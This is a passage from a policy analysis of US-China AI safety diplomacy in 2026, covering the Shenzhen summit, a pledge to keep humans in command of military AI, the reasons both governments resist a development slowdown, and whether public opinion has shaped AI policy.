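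In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as a model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They think such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. But China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Such channels can therefore fail when relations are worst and the two countries most need them.

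An incident channel between governments also depends on what those governments know. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only a week after it happened, so the White House would have had nothing to report during that week. The channel works much better if each government requires its own companies to report serious incidents quickly.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10th, Bessent described American expectations for the new dialogue rather than a joint plan. He said it should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reports that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

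Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19th. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes notes that the account doesn't describe any safety mechanism. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan is for the whole relationship, not specifically for AI.

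In public remarks in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". When asked what "minimum" meant, he replied that "we didn't get into the definition". The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) presented this as an agreement. The phrase appears to come only from Trump. It is not in EconoTimes' description of the Chinese ministry's account or in Global Times' report of Xinhua's account.

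Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also adopted a written declaration in Shenzhen. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* lists the declaration's subjects as strategic stability, international security, supplies of oil products and reform of the United Nations. AI wasn't among them, although the leaders could evidently agree on a text when they wanted one.

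The next day, Bessent announced the agreement on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second promise is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once an officer had launched the operation. It also fits American plans better, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command less than two months earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by November 28th how the agreement would work.

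The table compares these steps with the forms of cooperation set out earlier, which run from talks to limits with verification.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Form of cooperation | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Talks | Both, in separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed limit, without verification | Both |
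| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise to hold a dialogue | Talks | Both |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a line for reporting incidents | Talks and an incident channel | Both |
| Bessent's speech, November 10th | Exchange of testing practices expected | A possible start on shared testing methods | United States only |
| Shenzhen, November 19th | Humans take part in major military decisions | Agreed limit, without verification | United States only |
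| Shenzhen, November 19th | "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Too vague to place | United States only |

The two agreed limits restrict how armies use AI but do not limit the capabilities of the models that companies build. Neither would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or slowed the training of any model.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit, which Trump will host at his golf resort near Miami on December 14th and 15th. He and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, but Trump has since said that China will be represented, but not by whom, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) reports that the American agenda puts deregulation first and treats AI mainly as a subject for innovation. Anything the summit adds on AI safety is more likely to come from a private meeting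 between the two leaders than from the G20 as a whole.

### Why neither government has accepted a slowdown

The American refusal is partly about money. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he would accept "reasonable" rules for AI, but not ones that wiped out trillions of dollars. The refusal is also about China, since Bessent sees the American lead as the best defence against Chinese models.

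He also argued that the race is unrelated to the promise about military decisions. That argument is reasonable for a promise that requires neither army to give up much. It would not hold for a limit on development, because each country would be giving up what it is competing for.

Chinese leaders ask for more cooperation than Trump does. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, EconoTimes reports. This goes further than Bessent's exchange of testing practices, but it is not a limit on development. A pause in both countries now would leave China behind, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse one even if it trusted Washington completely. Chinese policymakers also seem to think the most extreme dangers are far off, so they see less benefit in waiting.

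The two refusals therefore have different causes. If American officials believed that China would stop, one of their main objections would disappear. Chinese officials might need both reassurance and something in return, such as access to chips. In the example at the start of this section, both governments preferred a joint pause to winning alone. A government that preferred to win alone would race regardless of what it believed about the other, whether it was ahead or behind.

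Each government can still point to the other's conduct to justify its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls because it feared Chinese progress. Chinese officials could easily see this as proof that Americans talk about safety while trying to hold China back.

### Whether public opinion has changed policy

Americans who want safety rules have had little effect on federal law. About 80% of respondents told Gallup that they would keep such rules even if doing so slowed AI development, but the main federal measures of 2026 were a voluntary review of new models and a voluntary accord with six companies. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced two bills to protect human judgement and accountability in military AI, the subject on which Trump and Xi later claimed to agree. Congress had passed neither bill when Trump returned from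 Shenzhen.

The administration tightened chip controls, although restrictions on sharing AI technology with China had less support in the polls (64% in one of them) than safety rules did. The comparison is rough because the questions came from different polls, but it suggests that the size of a majority matters less than whether the policy fits what the administration already wants. California and New York have passed binding laws, so public support may matter more in the states, though the laws don't prove that polls persuaded legislators.

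A poll about safety rules also can't show how many people would change their vote over them. Someone can favour strict rules and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. To find out whether a politician would lose votes by ignoring the 80%, pollsters could ask voters to name the issues that decided their vote, without first mentioning AI. They could also run a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between candidates who differ on AI as well as on the economy.

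Republicans lost seats in the November 2026 midterm elections, but there is no good evidence that AI was a reason. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that a farm trade deal with China could help Trump politically after these losses, and he describes AI and chips as harder subjects for the two countries. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that the election had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

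Trump's language did change. In September, he wanted to leave AI where it was, and after Shenzhen he spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" on which he and Xi would work together. The election came between those remarks, but so did several weeks of preparation for the summit and more warnings from AI companies. He was still denouncing "globalist" rules during the same trip, so the change may be more in tone than in policy.

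The fears of a few officials have had a clearer effect on policy than the polls. Trump signed his June order after Bessent and Susie Wiles pressed him over the danger of cyberattacks, and the White House blocked two Anthropic models because it feared what people could do with them. Unlike ordinary voters, company executives who want lighter rules also have direct access to the president.

The Chinese government probably influences public opinion more than the public influences the government. The state controls the main news outlets, and in the Tsinghua survey a few news reports changed how people rated the United States. The government could therefore build public support for a deal with Washington, or opposition to one. But Chinese leaders worry about unrest, so a visible disaster or heavy job losses could force them to respond.

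The US Congress will have more Democrats from January 2027, and some of them want much stricter AI rules. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. A congressional pause would be unilateral, so its supporters would have to explain what the United States should do if China kept developing advanced AI. They would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.
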